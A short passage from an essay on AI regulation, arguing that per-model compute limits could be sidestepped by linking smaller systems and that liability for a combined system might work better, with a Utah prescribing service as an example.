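Laws could counter the pressure, but they would have to apply to the combined system. A limit on the computing power used to train each model would not stop someone from connecting a hundred smaller ones. Liability might work better, since a court could look at what the whole system did. It would be harder to apply if the parts belonged to different companies. Utah's acne service stays narrow because prescribing requires the state's permission, but a company usually needs no permission to connect its own accounting,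 purchasing and email programs.
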